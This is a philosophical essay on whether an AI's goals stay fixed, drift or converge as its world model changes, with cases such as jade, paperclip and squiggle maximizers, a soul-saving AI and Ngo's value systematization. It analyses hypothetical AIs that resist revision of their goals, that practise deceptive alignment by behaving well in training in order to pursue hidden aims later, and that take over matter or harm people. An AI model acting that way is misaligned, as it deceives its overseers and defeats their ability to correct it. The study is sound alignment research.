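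Experiments have not settled how kind words refer. Devitt and Porter (2024), in *Two sorts of biological kind terms*, report that earlier experiments had led some philosophers to conclude that neither description alone nor causal history alone fixes the reference of even natural-kind words. They suspect that different words work differently, and take "rice" and "Rio de Janeiro Myrtle" as test cases. Bianchi, in *Kind terms and semantic uniformity*, still defends a single account against Schwartz's division between words like "pencil" and words like "tiger". Marconi instead divides artifact words themselves into at least three types, some of which refer through samples, some through descriptions and some through neither. If he is right, a designer who uses the word "paperclip" in a goal can't rely on a general theory of reference to specify what counts as one.

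### Jade, whales and heavy water

Even when a word names something natural, scientists don't always find one obvious kind in the samples. Craftsmen in China had carved nephrite, a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron, for thousands of years. In the eighteenth century, large quantities of jadeite, a very similar stone, began to arrive from Burma. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. If the word "jade" had followed the chemistry of the original samples, jadeite would not have been jade, but people call both stones jade today. LaPorte treats this as a real-life Twin Earth, according to the review of his book in Metapsychology. Putnam had compared jade to a planet with plenty of both H₂O and XYZ, and LaPorte replies that Putnam got the history wrong. Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, adds that the word had every feature of a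 natural-kind term until the 1860s.

Experts persuaded the public to stop calling whales fish. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of LaPorte's main lessons is that no consistent policy lies behind these outcomes. LaPorte concludes that scientists often decide to refine a word's meaning while seeming to report what it meant all along. He thinks such decisions have limits. People could have decided either way about whether whales were fish, but they couldn't correctly have decided that whales were rodents.

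Heavy water is a harder case for LaPorte, who imagines a planet with oceans of it and argues that chemists could have decided that it isn't water. Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, replies that this would have been a worse category. Only about 150 in a million hydrogen atoms on Earth are the heavy kind, so nobody here could have found a natural pool of heavy water and given it a separate name. She also argues that a term for heavy water *as something other than water* wouldn't support reliable predictions from one sample to the next. But she thinks LaPorte's argument works better in biology, where rival schools classify the same animals differently. How much people must decide for themselves, rather than learn from science, therefore varies with the word. They must decide a great deal about "paperclip", because there is no chemistry of paperclips to appeal to, only the various reasons people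 have for caring about them.

### One specimen, three readings

Suppose a stationery company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible and gives it a specimen, a steel clip 33 millimetres long that weighs about half a gram and has three bends. The specimen can't be the whole definition. Inventors have patented separate types of paper clip, all belonging to the same general kind, and designers keep changing them, according to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even after the AI learns all of physics, what it builds will depend on whether its goal concerns the clip's shape, its function or its maker's intention.

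If anything with the right shape counts as a paperclip, the AI will make its paperclips as small as it can. A chain of 100 carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻²¹ grams. If such a chain could hold three bends, the mass of one ordinary clip would be enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁰ of them. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, gives paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles as its example of a nearly worthless goal, hence the thought experiment's new name. If the company had specified steel and a length of 33 millimetres, the AI would make ordinary clips until it ran out of iron. People chose the shape, but neither version of the goal mentions them, so the AI has no use for people or paper once it controls its own factories.

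If function is what counts, the AI must make things that can hold sheets of paper together and release them undamaged. No paper has to exist, since the clips only need to be able to hold it. But each clip has to fit around at least two sheets, which are about 0.2 millimetres thick together, so molecular squiggles don't qualify. Perhaps a clip one millimetre long would do. If it kept the specimen's proportions, the AI could make about 36,000 of them from the specimen's metal. The AI could also abandon bent wire and make whatever tiny gripper took the fewest resources, because anything that can do the job counts, just as a snow-coaster can pass for a wok if it can be used as one.

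This assumes that function means a bare capacity. Marconi distinguishes an artifact's function from its *point*, the role it has in its users' lives. Pencils leave marks, but part of their point is that the marks are easy to erase, which is useful to people who change their minds. An alien couldn't learn this by examining pencils and would have to study the people who use them. Paperclips similarly suit people who want papers together now and apart later. If a clip counts only while it serves that purpose, the AI needs paper and someone who wants it fastened. Filling a planet with clerks would serve its goal. Filling it with robots that clip and unclip blank sheets might too, if the definition allows robots to have purposes. Marconi observes that we still call mobile phones "phones", despite their different shape and mechanism, because they continue the old role. By the same reasoning, the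 button that attaches a file to an email, which many programs show as a paperclip, might actually be one.

Thomasson's condition gives a third goal, to make things that result from an intention to make paperclips. In mechanised production, she counts as makers both the designers of the machinery and customers who order goods under a specific enough description, so the company's staff qualify as long as they keep ordering. But the AI might qualify too, if it can have intentions. Its goal would then still depend on facts about dead human makers, and it would need an accurate record of what they had in mind, but it wouldn't need any living ones.

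Thomasson also lets artifact kinds change over time, so each maker's idea needs only to *largely* match that of some earlier group. Suppose each maker in a series copies the previous one's paperclips at nine-tenths of the size. After about 150 rounds, a 33-millimetre clip has shrunk to a few nanometres. Thomasson needn't call the result a paperclip, because for loosely defined kinds she offers only a necessary condition. But an AI that treated that condition as sufficient could end up making squiggles through a series of small changes in what makers intend.

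The company could close the loophole by counting only human intentions and fixing the idea of a paperclip as it is now. The AI would then have to keep people alive to order paperclips. This goal depends on living humans more than any of the others, but that isn't much comfort, because the AI would prefer people who did nothing but order paperclips and would have a reason to breed them.

The AI knows the same physics in every version of the goal. That knowledge removes the connection to humans only when the goal itself never referred to them, as when it defines paperclips by shape or by capacity alone.

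### From an unnatural kind to an unstable goal

Taylor's remark supports convergence only if we can infer from "paperclips are not a natural kind" that the goal of making them won't last. Jade is some evidence against that inference, although human tastes aren't utility functions. Buyers have been able to learn since the 1860s that jade is two minerals. Dealers price the two differently, but buyers have neither lost interest in jade nor all settled on one mineral.

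An AI could protect such a desire more easily than a jade collector can. An engineering drawing of the specimen, with tolerances, might take up only a few kilobytes. The maker's reading would require an archive of human intentions, but the AI could store that too and keep it unchanged while its understanding of physics changed. Or it could keep the specimen itself and a rule for comparing things with it. Any of these could keep the boundary fixed, even if it is complicated and arbitrary.

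A theory of reference doesn't directly explain what motivates an agent. Suppose Oscar and his double on Twin Earth each build a robot to collect "water". The robots run the same program, but their builders' words refer to different liquids. If somebody swaps the robots in 1750, each will fill its tank exactly as the other would have. The difference in reference will affect what they do only if they learn chemistry and their program requires them to check what their original samples were made of. Similarly, an AI could understand that English speakers wouldn't call a molecular squiggle a paperclip and still go on making squiggles. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Natural Kinds* treats what kinds are and how words refer to them as separate questions, and what an agent will pursue is a third question.

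Multicore and colleagues argue that a paperclip maximiser would not revise its goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. Armstrong similarly argues that agents will protect their goals. Neither argument covers the period when the AI is still deciding what counts as a paperclip.

### If nobody has written the definition

Believers in convergence can use this gap to support their view. A stored drawing protects the goal only if somebody stored one, and engineers now mostly train AI systems on examples. The examples would be ordinary clips on desks, which fit all three readings. The readings conflict only when a powerful AI looks for unusual ways to succeed, and by then it may have no instructions about which one to follow. LaPorte's cases suggest that more science won't settle which reading to follow, so the AI will have to use some standard of its own. Taylor expects goals that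 reuse an agent's existing concepts to have shorter descriptions. If the AI's standard favours brevity, each decision could therefore move the goal slightly away from office use and towards physics, and, as with the shrinking clips, no single step need look like giving up on paperclips.

The arithmetic of maximising could push the same way. Suppose the AI thinks there is one chance in a billion that shape alone matters, and otherwise believes that only ordinary clips count. If it makes half a gram of matter into an ordinary clip, it gets one paperclip for certain. If it makes the same matter into squiggles, the expected number is

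10⁻⁹ × 2.5 × 10²⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹¹.

So the AI makes squiggles, even though it is almost sure they are worthless. An AI that wanted staples or teacups would reason similarly and choose whichever interpretation allowed the smallest ones. This seems to be the best argument that a paperclip goal would move, and it doesn't require the AI to be confused about anything.

Still, these pushes work only on an AI that favors short descriptions, or one that adds up paperclips from different readings as if they were all the same unit. A designer could instead have the AI score each reading from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most it could achieve on that reading. The one-in-a-billion reading would then get only a one-in-a-billion weight, and the AI would make ordinary clips. Even where the pushes work, they don't make different goals converge. An AI making the smallest possible paperclip shapes and an AI making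 the smallest possible teacup shapes would still produce different things and compete for the same atoms.

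## Souls and heaven: goals whose object turns out not to exist

An AI's goal can concern something that never existed, whereas there are paperclips to make however an AI interprets the word "paperclip". Tegmark imagines an AI programmed to maximize the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and their consciousness, and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark asks "Now what?" and doesn't say what the AI would do.

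### Why Tegmark thinks the goal is in danger

Tegmark's argument starts from a claim by Bostrom and the physicist Steve Omohundro that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to improve its hardware, software and world model, because all three help it achieve the goal. It also has a reason to keep the goal, since an AI that stops caring about souls will save fewer of them. Tegmark thinks these two reasons can conflict. A better world model may help the AI pursue its old goal, but the AI may also learn from it that the goal was "misguided, meaningless or even undefined". He suspects that an AI could discover the same about the goal "maximize the meaningfulness of human life".

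As evidence, Tegmark (2017) notes in *Friendly AI* that people often change their goals as they grow up, and asks how many adults are still motivated by watching Teletubbies. He also compares an AI's programmed goal to the "goal" of human genes, to get themselves copied. People now understand that goal but find it banal, and they use contraceptives because they feel loyal to their own desires rather than to their genes. An AI that understood where its goal came from might find it banal too.

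Tegmark's comparison with contraception doesn't support his point about souls. As he explains, evolution gave people desires for things like sex and sweet food, which used to result in more copies of their genes. It didn't give them the goal of making copies. People also used contraceptives long before Darwin, so they didn't abandon a goal because they had learned some biology. The comparison does show that a training process can aim at one thing and produce an agent that wants another. If engineers trained the soul AI by rewarding it for filling churches, it might simply want full churches, and learning that there are no souls wouldn't change that goal.

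### Goals that stay defined

Tegmark looks for goals that no discovery could undermine. He treats everything as an arrangement of particles, so a fully defined goal has to rank the possible arrangements, of which there are more than a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Most contain no people, planets or stars, and human words like "good" and "meaningful" come from evolution in very different conditions. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, can be defined exactly, but maximizing it could leave a uniform universe in which nothing happens. He names five other quantities that can probably be defined in terms of particles:

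- the fraction of all matter that is in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*
- "causal entropy", a rough measure of how many future options remain open
- the AI's ability to predict the future
- the computing capacity of the universe
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi equates with integrated information

Tegmark doesn't expect goals like these to protect people. He says humans are a historical accident, not the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with such a goal could do better by eliminating them. Taken literally, the claim about optimality is false, because one can always define a function that scores arrangements by how closely they resemble the present Earth. It also seems to conflict with the first quantity on his list, the fraction of matter in a particular organism, if that organism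 is human. But he has a point even there, because the bodies of all living people make up less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass. An AI maximizing that fraction would try to change nearly everything, and would keep people in whatever conditions used the least other matter. Probably no *simple* physical quantity is highest when people live roughly as they would like to.

Tegmark's claim that physical goals are guaranteed to stay well defined is too strong. Physicists revise their quantities too, as they did with mass and simultaneity, and general relativity has no generally accepted way to add up the total energy of an expanding universe. Tegmark also points out that physics may have no well-defined end of time at which to check how the particles are arranged. This is a problem for his own candidate goals, because an AI that wants the most computing capacity at one particular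 moment will build differently from one that wants the highest total over all time, and physics gives no reason to prefer either goal.

The idea that a goal has to rank particle arrangements is also open to question. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* calls a view of this kind "reductive utility" and argues against it. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), people can keep their values when their low-level knowledge changes radically, because they don't define those values at the low level. This gives some reason to think a goal about happiness could survive such a change, since the concept helps predict what people do whatever happiness turns out to be made of. It doesn't help with souls, because in Tegmark's story there is nothing at any level for the word to refer to.

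### From "defined" to "adopted"

If physical goals were the only ones safe from new discoveries, engineers who wanted a durable goal would know what to choose, but an AI with some other goal wouldn't necessarily switch. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why switching needs a further cause. An agent that is considering a new goal can only use its current goal to compare the two.

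The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems was worthier. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for this reason must have had a different goal all along, something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He concedes that this is a bit circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Still, the same reasoning applies to an AI that gives up souls for entropy. Such an AI must already have had a rule like "if the goal becomes undefined, adopt the nearest one that is defined". Somebody could write that rule, but they would also have to define "nearest".

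A paperclip maximizer resists a new goal because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. But if the soul AI assigns 0 to every world without souls, it loses nothing from a change that takes effect only in those worlds. Before it learns whether souls exist, it should be willing to accept an extra instruction such as "if there are no souls, maximize entropy" in return for the slightest help with saving souls, provided it trusts the test for their existence. So Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their goals is weakest here.

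This makes the soul AI easy to push toward a physical quantity, but just as easy to push toward anything else. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. It threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximizer adopts its goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. The paperclip maximizer agrees because that gets it more paperclips. Its new goal is to preserve ecosystems only because the stronger AI wanted that. The soul AI would agree to change its goal for even less.

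Häggström, crediting Armstrong, also suggests thinking of a changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. Such paths might be able to end almost anywhere, at a few points, at a single point, or nowhere. Tegmark's quantities would be the few points only if other goals moved toward them. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström had already examined "Tegmark's physics challenge" and three others, and judged them "far from conclusive".

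### What the AI might do instead

What the soul AI does will depend on the value *u* that its utility function gives to a world without souls. Let *p* be the probability that souls exist, and let S be the number that reach heaven if they do. The expected utility of an action *a* is

*p* · E[S | *a*, souls exist] + (1 − *p*) · *u*.

If *u* is undefined, the sum is undefined for every action as soon as *p* is less than 1. An AI built this way would stop functioning at its first doubt about souls, long before it had a complete science of the mind. De Blanc says that an agent has to resolve an ontological crisis before it can make plans, and this AI has no way to do so. Human Iterations argues that a possible mind need not be stable, and gives the example of utility functions that don't map coherently onto physics. The argument seems right for this design, but engineers would notice the crash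 and probably replace the undefined value with a number.

A world without souls has none in heaven, so the obvious number to assign it is 0. If *p*, the probability that souls exist, is exactly 0, the AI then values all outcomes equally, and its tie-breaking rule determines everything it does. If *p* is even slightly above 0, the AI acts as if souls exist, much as AIXI-atomic keeps pursuing diamonds made of classical atoms. The AI cares about nothing else, so even a one-in-a-billion chance is enough, because with about eight billion people alive it still leaves an average of about eight souls to save.

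The bet doesn't have to resemble the AI's old behaviour. Suppose the AI once believed that souls affect people's brains and that churchgoing saves them. It thought this doctrine a million times more likely than a rival one, in which souls leave no physical trace and only people buried at sea reach heaven. Brain science then makes the first doctrine a trillion times less likely but doesn't count against the second. The second is now a million times more probable than the first, so the AI abandons its churches and starts arranging burials at sea. An observer could easily conclude that the AI's goal had changed, although only its beliefs had.

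A second goal could end the bet on souls. If the AI also cared a little about clean streets, it would work on those instead once the expected number of souls became small enough. Humans are in this position because they always care about other things too. The LessWrong entry *ontological crisis* uses a believer's loss of faith as its human example and describes how the person must then reconstruct their preferences, but an AI with a single goal has no other preferences to start from.

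Or the AI could make souls. Schwartz argued that if pencils turned out never to have existed, people could manufacture some to fit the old description. Similarly, if the goal describes a soul as whatever carries a person's memories and character past death, software might fit that description, with a simulated paradise as heaven. The AI would presumably use the smallest programs that qualified. But if the goal specifies an immaterial substance created by God, no software would qualify. *Secrets of the eliminati* describes a similar choice for people who don't believe in souls, who can either reduce mental states to smaller components or stop talking about mental states.

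Arbital gives the example of aliens with a built-in sense that it is right to do whatever their all-knowing Hive Queen commands. If they learn that she isn't all-knowing, they might accept commands from a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build a superintelligent one. Unlike humans who thought that goodness was whatever God wants, they have no earlier feelings to go back to, as people could with caloric. An AI with a handwritten goal would have the same problem.

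The AI might also go on promoting compassion and church attendance for their own sake, if its training had made it care about them directly. An AI that works everything out from one utility function wouldn't, because these were only means to saving souls.

### Translating heaven and hell

An AI that used de Blanc's translation procedure would never conclude that the object of its goal didn't exist, because the procedure matches every state in the new model to some state, or mixture of states, in the old one. Suppose that in the old model a person is virtuous, wicked, in heaven or in hell. Virtuous people go to heaven when they die, wicked people go to hell, and nobody leaves either place. The AI can see whether a living person is kind, but it has no sensor data about the dead. In the new model a person is kind, unkind or dead.

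Kind people match virtuous ones and unkind people match wicked ones. "Dead" has to match heaven with some probability *q* and hell with probability 1 − *q*. If the virtuous and the wicked die at the same rate *d*, the part of de Blanc's total that depends on *q* is, for each action,

(1 + *d*) · (−ln *q* − ln(1 − *q*)).

This is smallest when *q* is one half, so each death counts as half a soul in heaven, however the person lived. The AI no longer has a reason to care about virtue and gains a reason to hasten deaths. If the old model had also included a permanent limbo, each death would have counted as about a third of a soul.

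Suppose a second AI wants to keep souls out of hell. While they believe the old model, both AIs try to make people virtuous. After the translation, each death counts as half a soul in hell, so the second AI tries to prevent deaths while the first tries to cause them. Their goals ended up further apart even though both AIs learned the same science and translated their goals by the same rule.

*Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes a similar case in humans, in which two people with very similar values come to live by different ones. Both object to coercion on principle, and both come to see the mind as a collection of parts that put pressure on one another, for instance through guilt. One decides that the principle covers only coercing other people, while the other decides that it also covers forcing oneself, and lets moral guilt have less control.

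De Blanc suggests that a programmer could translate the goal into many possible ontologies before turning the agent on. Someone checking the results might notice that a death was worth half a soul, and could then add a fifth state to the old model for people who have no afterlife.

### Whether real values always survive

A natural reply is that real values survive any change of ontology. Believers who lose their faith may still value God and regard the world as worse than they had thought. Or they may realise that they had really valued a sense of purpose, or had obeyed God only as a means to something else. On this view, only their beliefs have changed in each case.

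As it stands, this is a definition rather than a finding, because it fits any outcome. If a former believer takes up chess with equal devotion, we can say that he valued absorbing work all along. Testing it would require identifying the real values before the change and checking whether they survived. That is very hard with humans but easy with the heaven AI, whose utility function was specified in advance, with souls in heaven worth 1 and everything else worth 0. After the translation, its goal concerns deaths. Replying that souls were never its real value would make "real" mean only "whatever survives", and an AI could then have no real values and still be dangerous.

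## Molecular squiggles: whether simpler world models make simpler goals

The agents that wanted diamonds, paperclips and souls all started with a goal that somebody had written down. In Yudkowsky's current version of the paperclip story, nobody writes the goal down. Engineers train an AI to do something useful, and it comes out of training wanting to fill the universe with a tiny, useless molecular shape that they never asked for. If most goals ended up like this regardless of what the engineers were aiming at, the convergence claim would be true, but the goals would converge on something worthless to people.

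An AI might make tiny things without changing its goal, because more of them fit into the same amount of matter. Or a more intelligent AI might simplify its goal along with the rest of its world model, until only something like a squiggle remained. People often treat these as one argument, but a better world model would change the goal only if the second is right.

### How paperclips became squiggles

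The earliest known mention of a paperclip-making AI is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. While discussing hostile AIs, he referred in passing to a pure computational intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, without explaining how an AI would come to have that goal. Bostrom (2003) used the example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presented that summer. The first use illustrates that a superintelligence needn't have humanlike motives, since its only goal could be something as arbitrary as making paperclips. The second shows how a big mistake by well-meaning programmers in designing a goal system could lead an AI to turn the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

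It isn't clear who had the idea first. Bostrom must have written the paper some time before the conference, and he and Yudkowsky knew each other's work. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 for an earlier and more detailed message that he remembered writing, but nobody seems to have found it. The wiki entry by Multicore and colleagues has credited Bostrom, conversations between the two, and Yudkowsky's mailing-list message at different times.

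Many people took the paperclip maximizer to be an *outer* alignment failure, in which people give an AI the wrong goal. In their reading, someone foolishly orders paperclips and gets far too many. According to Multicore and colleagues, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an *inner* alignment failure, in which training produces an AI whose goal differs from the one people tried to give it. In 2018 he described an AI whose utility function looks to us as if someone had picked it at random, and which happens to get the most utility per gram from molecules shaped like paperclips. The name "squiggle maximizer" avoids suggesting that anyone wanted paperclips.

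The 2003 message is too short to confirm or refute this, and at least one reader has concluded that Yudkowsky misremembers. But Bostrom's paper doesn't support the popular version very well either, because nobody in it orders paperclips. The programmers make an unspecified mistake, and the AI makes paperclips as a result. The story of a foolish order seems to come mostly from later retellings.

If someone told an AI to make paperclips, whether that instruction would still make sense under a better theory of physics would depend partly on what "paperclip" refers to. In Yudkowsky's version, the goal was never about paperclips, so there is no instruction to reinterpret. Instead, we need to know what in the AI's development produced a goal about tiny shapes.

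### Small things score more points

Yudkowsky's own reason for expecting small shapes is that, if each item scores one point, the smallest items that still count give the most points per gram. An AI would therefore shrink paperclips defined only by their shape. He compares this to people buying cookies for a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars, so that they can afford more fun later.

A one-gram steel clip contains about 10²² atoms. Suppose an AI scores a point for every copy of some pattern, and that 1,000 atoms are enough for a copy. The steel would earn one point as a single large copy and about 10¹⁹ points as small ones. Even if the AI wasted 99.9 per cent of the steel making the small copies, it would still score about 10¹⁶ times as many points as it would with the large one.

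The sum works for some goals and fails for others. Let *f*(*n*) be the score for an item made of *n* atoms. An AI with N atoms can make N/*n* such items, for a total score of

N · *f*(*n*)/*n*.

Since N is fixed, the AI will choose the size that gives the most points per atom, *f*(*n*)/*n*. In the table, *m* is the smallest number of atoms that makes an item of the right kind.

| What the AI scores | Score for an item of *n* atoms | Best size |
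|---|---|---|
| The number of items | 1 | *m* atoms |
| A quality that grows slowly with size | √*n* | *m* atoms |
| Total mass | *n* | Any size |
| Links between parts, if every atom in an item links to every other | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | One item containing all the atoms |

An AI that wanted to maximize complexity would have even less reason to make squiggles than one with the goal in the last row. If it wanted matter whose shortest full description was as long as possible, copies would add almost nothing, because a description of one squiggle could cover the rest by giving their number and locations. The AI would try to make every part of the universe different.

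The smallest item that counts may also be quite large. Multicore and colleagues mention an AI that maximizes smiles as a stand-in for human happiness and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The faces can be tiny if only their shape matters. But an AI that wanted as many living human adults as possible would need about 10²⁷ atoms for each one, and an AI that wanted mechanical clocks would need enough atoms for working gears. The counting argument predicts that the items will be small for their kind, but it doesn't predict which kind.

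None of this involves a change of ontology, since an AI that knew only the chemistry of 1900 could do the same calculation. Better physics might show it how to build smaller patterns, but it would already have preferred smaller ones. The AI that counts clocks and the AI that counts smiles also don't converge on the same goal, though a human observer might find their results equally pointless.

When asked how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to mainly value small molecular squiggles, Yudkowsky suggested odds of about 1 to 3, or one chance in four. He added that he had never considered the question before and wouldn't be surprised to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. An error of up to two orders of magnitude in the odds allows probabilities from about 0.3 per cent to 97 per cent, so the estimate has little value as a forecast.

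He also denies that much depends on it. His case for worrying about AI needs the squiggles to be worthless, and nickel squiggles the size of a solar system would be just as worthless as molecular ones. He wouldn't even be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far *more* complicated than human ones. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, might create preferences much faster than evolution and experience do in people. Many of these preferences might survive when the AI reflects on them, though he thinks that fairly unlikely. Or random detail might get into the AI's first attempts at reflection and stay there. So Yudkowsky, the person most closely associated with squiggles, has not committed himself to the view that intelligence makes goals simple.

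### Ngo's argument from compression

In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument for that view with three premises: intelligence compresses representations, the simplest goals resemble squiggle-maximizing, and nothing prevents an increasingly intelligent AI from moving toward them. Ngo offered it as his own reconstruction of Yudkowsky's case and said he wasn't endorsing it or claiming that Yudkowsky would. Yudkowsky disagreed with the emphasis on compression.

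Ngo treats intelligence as the ability to find and use patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can store "cat" and a few unusual details instead of every pixel. Hutter has long argued that intelligence is closely related to compression, and created a prize for compressing text. The success of language models, which learn largely by predicting text, counts in favour of this idea. Ngo infers that superintelligent agents will face strong pressure to compress their representations, however they are trained. An AI has to represent its goal somehow, so he expects the goal to be compressed too.

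Next he asks which goals are simplest, and looks for two features, decomposability and broad scope. A goal is *decomposable* if an agent can evaluate the whole by evaluating small parts separately, such as regions of space, moments or possible worlds, and adding up the results. An agent can check each cubic nanometre for squiggles, which it couldn't do for justice. Broad scope makes a goal simpler because limits can be hard to define. "Squiggles in this room" requires a definition of a room, and human ideas about rooms have many awkward cases. "Squiggles anywhere that light from here could reach" is more precise. Ngo suggested goals with no limit at all until Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions break some standard conditions of rationality. Ngo rightly calls his reasoning about simplicity vague and speculative.

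An AI that knows it is in training might behave well to win people's trust and pursue its own goal later, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. An AI that wanted to make squiggles could therefore keep that goal through training, even though engineers would penalise it for making them. Almost any large-scale goal would give an AI a reason to behave well in training, so its behaviour would hardly depend on which goal it had. Engineers also commonly use *regularization*, a pressure toward simpler networks. Because training on behaviour would do little to keep the goal from changing, regularization could simplify it, and an AI that started with decent aims could become steadily worse while its behaviour stayed the same.

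However, simplicity can't be the only pressure. The simplest utility function gives every outcome the same value, and an AI that had it would want nothing. In Ngo's story, training would select against such an AI because it would have no reason to behave well. But if training selects for good behaviour, the pressure toward simplicity applies to everything that produces the behaviour, and the goal is only one part of that.

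*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that discussions of simplicity have usually considered a goal in isolation rather than the whole configuration of weights, the numbers that determine what a network does. A squiggle maximizer in training has to work out that making squiggles requires power, that gaining power requires being deployed, and that being deployed requires a high score. An AI that wants the high score itself can skip this reasoning. If an AI does nothing in training except pursue reward, the parts of the network that would make it act otherwise might gradually disappear, leaving a reward-seeker. Training may therefore favor a longer goal that needs hardly any reasoning over a short one that needs a long chain of it.

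Speed could also favour reward-seekers, or it could favour a "kludge", a collection of separate drives that each work in a few situations. Other considerations favour an AI with long-term goals, including the large number of such goals that would motivate good behaviour in training. *The behavioral selection model* lists these pressures without establishing how strong they are, and says little about reflection, through which a powerful AI might rethink its motives. So it doesn't refute Ngo's argument, but it does show that even if networks prefer simplicity, it doesn't follow that their goals will be squiggles.

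### From compression to order

Ngo soon revised his first premise because a heavily compressed theory can be slow to use. In principle, chemistry follows from the Standard Model, physicists' basic theory of particles, but using that theory to predict what everyday materials will do is very hard. Even a superintelligence would save time by storing many of the theory's consequences alongside it, which would make its compressed representation larger.

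Ngo gives the example of a park ranger who knows many facts about the park's animals and then learns the theory of evolution. In practice it is better for the ranger to keep all these facts, though in theory some could be forgotten and derived again when needed. The theory gives the ranger new categories, such as kin altruism, that show how the facts fit together and help to predict how unfamiliar animals will behave. Ngo therefore replaces compression with *systematicity*, roughly the extent to which an agent organises its representations in a hierarchy, with simple principles at the top from which it could recover the rest. He compares a simple mind to a company with few employees, and a systematic mind to a company with few competing power blocs. He admits that he can't rigorously justify the claim that intelligence increases systematicity, though the ranger example makes it plausible.

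The revision weakens the argument for squiggles more than Ngo acknowledges. The ranger who learns about evolution still knows what a fox is, and can still want foxes to thrive. If an AI can keep detailed facts alongside its general principles, it should be able to keep a detailed goal too.

Ngo has two replies. One is that goals and beliefs aren't clearly separate, because wanting something is a lot like believing that it would be good. The other is that an agent has practical reasons to systematize its goals. Conflicting goals make it difficult to act coherently, and an agent that optimizes hard will seek out unusual cases that its old categories don't cover. Deciding each case arbitrarily would make its concepts enormously complicated, so it has reason to look for principles instead, which means systematizing its goals. Moral philosophers face the same choice when a thought experiment goes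 against their theory, and either add an exception or accept the strange conclusion.

The practical reasons for simplifying goals are stronger than the analogy with beliefs. Evidence can show that a belief is false, and a simpler belief that fits the evidence equally well is often more likely to be true. Nothing similar makes a simpler goal more correct. But a single principle would help an agent that has two goals and no way to choose between them.

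### Utilitarians and hedonium

Ngo had described this process the year before in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent them as examples or special cases of something simpler and broader. Scientists did this to their beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's. Ngo's clearest example for values is utilitarianism, the view that the right thing to do is whatever produces the most welfare. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral feelings as other people, then come to regard honesty, kindness and dignity as rules of thumb for increasing welfare. They still behave like everyone else most of the time, but in unusual cases someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may start lying when lying would increase welfare.

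Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is. Some define it by a list of goods, which preserves much of what people care about but takes a long time to state. Others count the satisfaction of preferences, so they must treat a pointless preference like any other. Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure. The most extreme of them would fill the universe with *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, with no need for people. Ngo says that once scientists knew which small brain circuits produced happiness best, making hedonium would be a kind of squiggle-maximizing.

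The route to hedonium combines both arguments for tiny things. Someone who goes from valuing honesty, kindness and dignity to valuing only pleasure has changed their goal. They needn't change it again to prefer hedonium to happy people, because anyone who cares only about the total amount of pleasure has a reason to get as much as possible out of each gram. So only the first step is evidence that minds simplify their values.

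Utilitarianism is also evidence that people stop simplifying their goals at some point. Pleasure may be complicated to define in terms of neurons, and a philosopher who wanted only simplicity could choose to maximize the number of electrons instead. Utilitarians don't, presumably because electrons have nothing to do with what they originally cared about. The goal they reach depends on the values they started with, and hedonium is at least made of something that people value.

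Ngo finds it somewhat worrying that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism correlates with intelligence in humans. Critics answered that most philosophers reject the view, that many who profess it still raise families and listen to complex music, and that the range of human intelligence is too narrow to tell us much about a superintelligence. Education might also explain some of the correlation. A commenter on *Value systematization* suggests that science teaches people to look for unifying principles, which they then do in morality too. The commenter cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that educated Westerners are especially inclined to ground morality in harm. An AI could learn this habit from human writing, but an equally intelligent AI with different training might not.

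### A shorter description of the same goal

The pseudonymous critic sunwillrise thinks Ngo confuses two meanings of "simpler". Suppose an AI has to choose a number from 1 to 10, and its goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If it then learns the concept of an even number, it can describe its goal in fewer bits. This makes the description simpler but not the goal itself, since the AI will still accept exactly the same numbers.

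A little notation makes the disagreement clearer. Let K(*g*, O) be the number of bits it takes to describe goal *g* in ontology O, and let O₀ and O₁ be the old and new ontologies. The even-number AI illustrates

K(*g*, O₁) < K(*g*, O₀),

where the goal is the same on both sides. For goals to drift toward squiggles, the AI must instead *replace* its goal with another one, *g*′, such that

K(*g*′, O₁) < K(*g*, O₁).

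The first inequality doesn't imply the second. If anything, it makes the second less likely to hold, because an AI that can describe its old goal more briefly has less to gain by giving it up.

The example still leaves room for Ngo's argument. Suppose someone adds 11 and 12 to the numbers on offer. An AI that stored the original list has no instructions about 12, while an AI that stored "even" will accept it. Compressing the list to "even" preserved the goal for the old numbers but extended it to a new one. Similarly, a short description of everything an AI was rewarded for in training might fit all of those cases and still lead the AI to pursue something bizarre once it can build molecules to order. This could happen only if the AI didn't already care about anything that would rule out the bizarre option.

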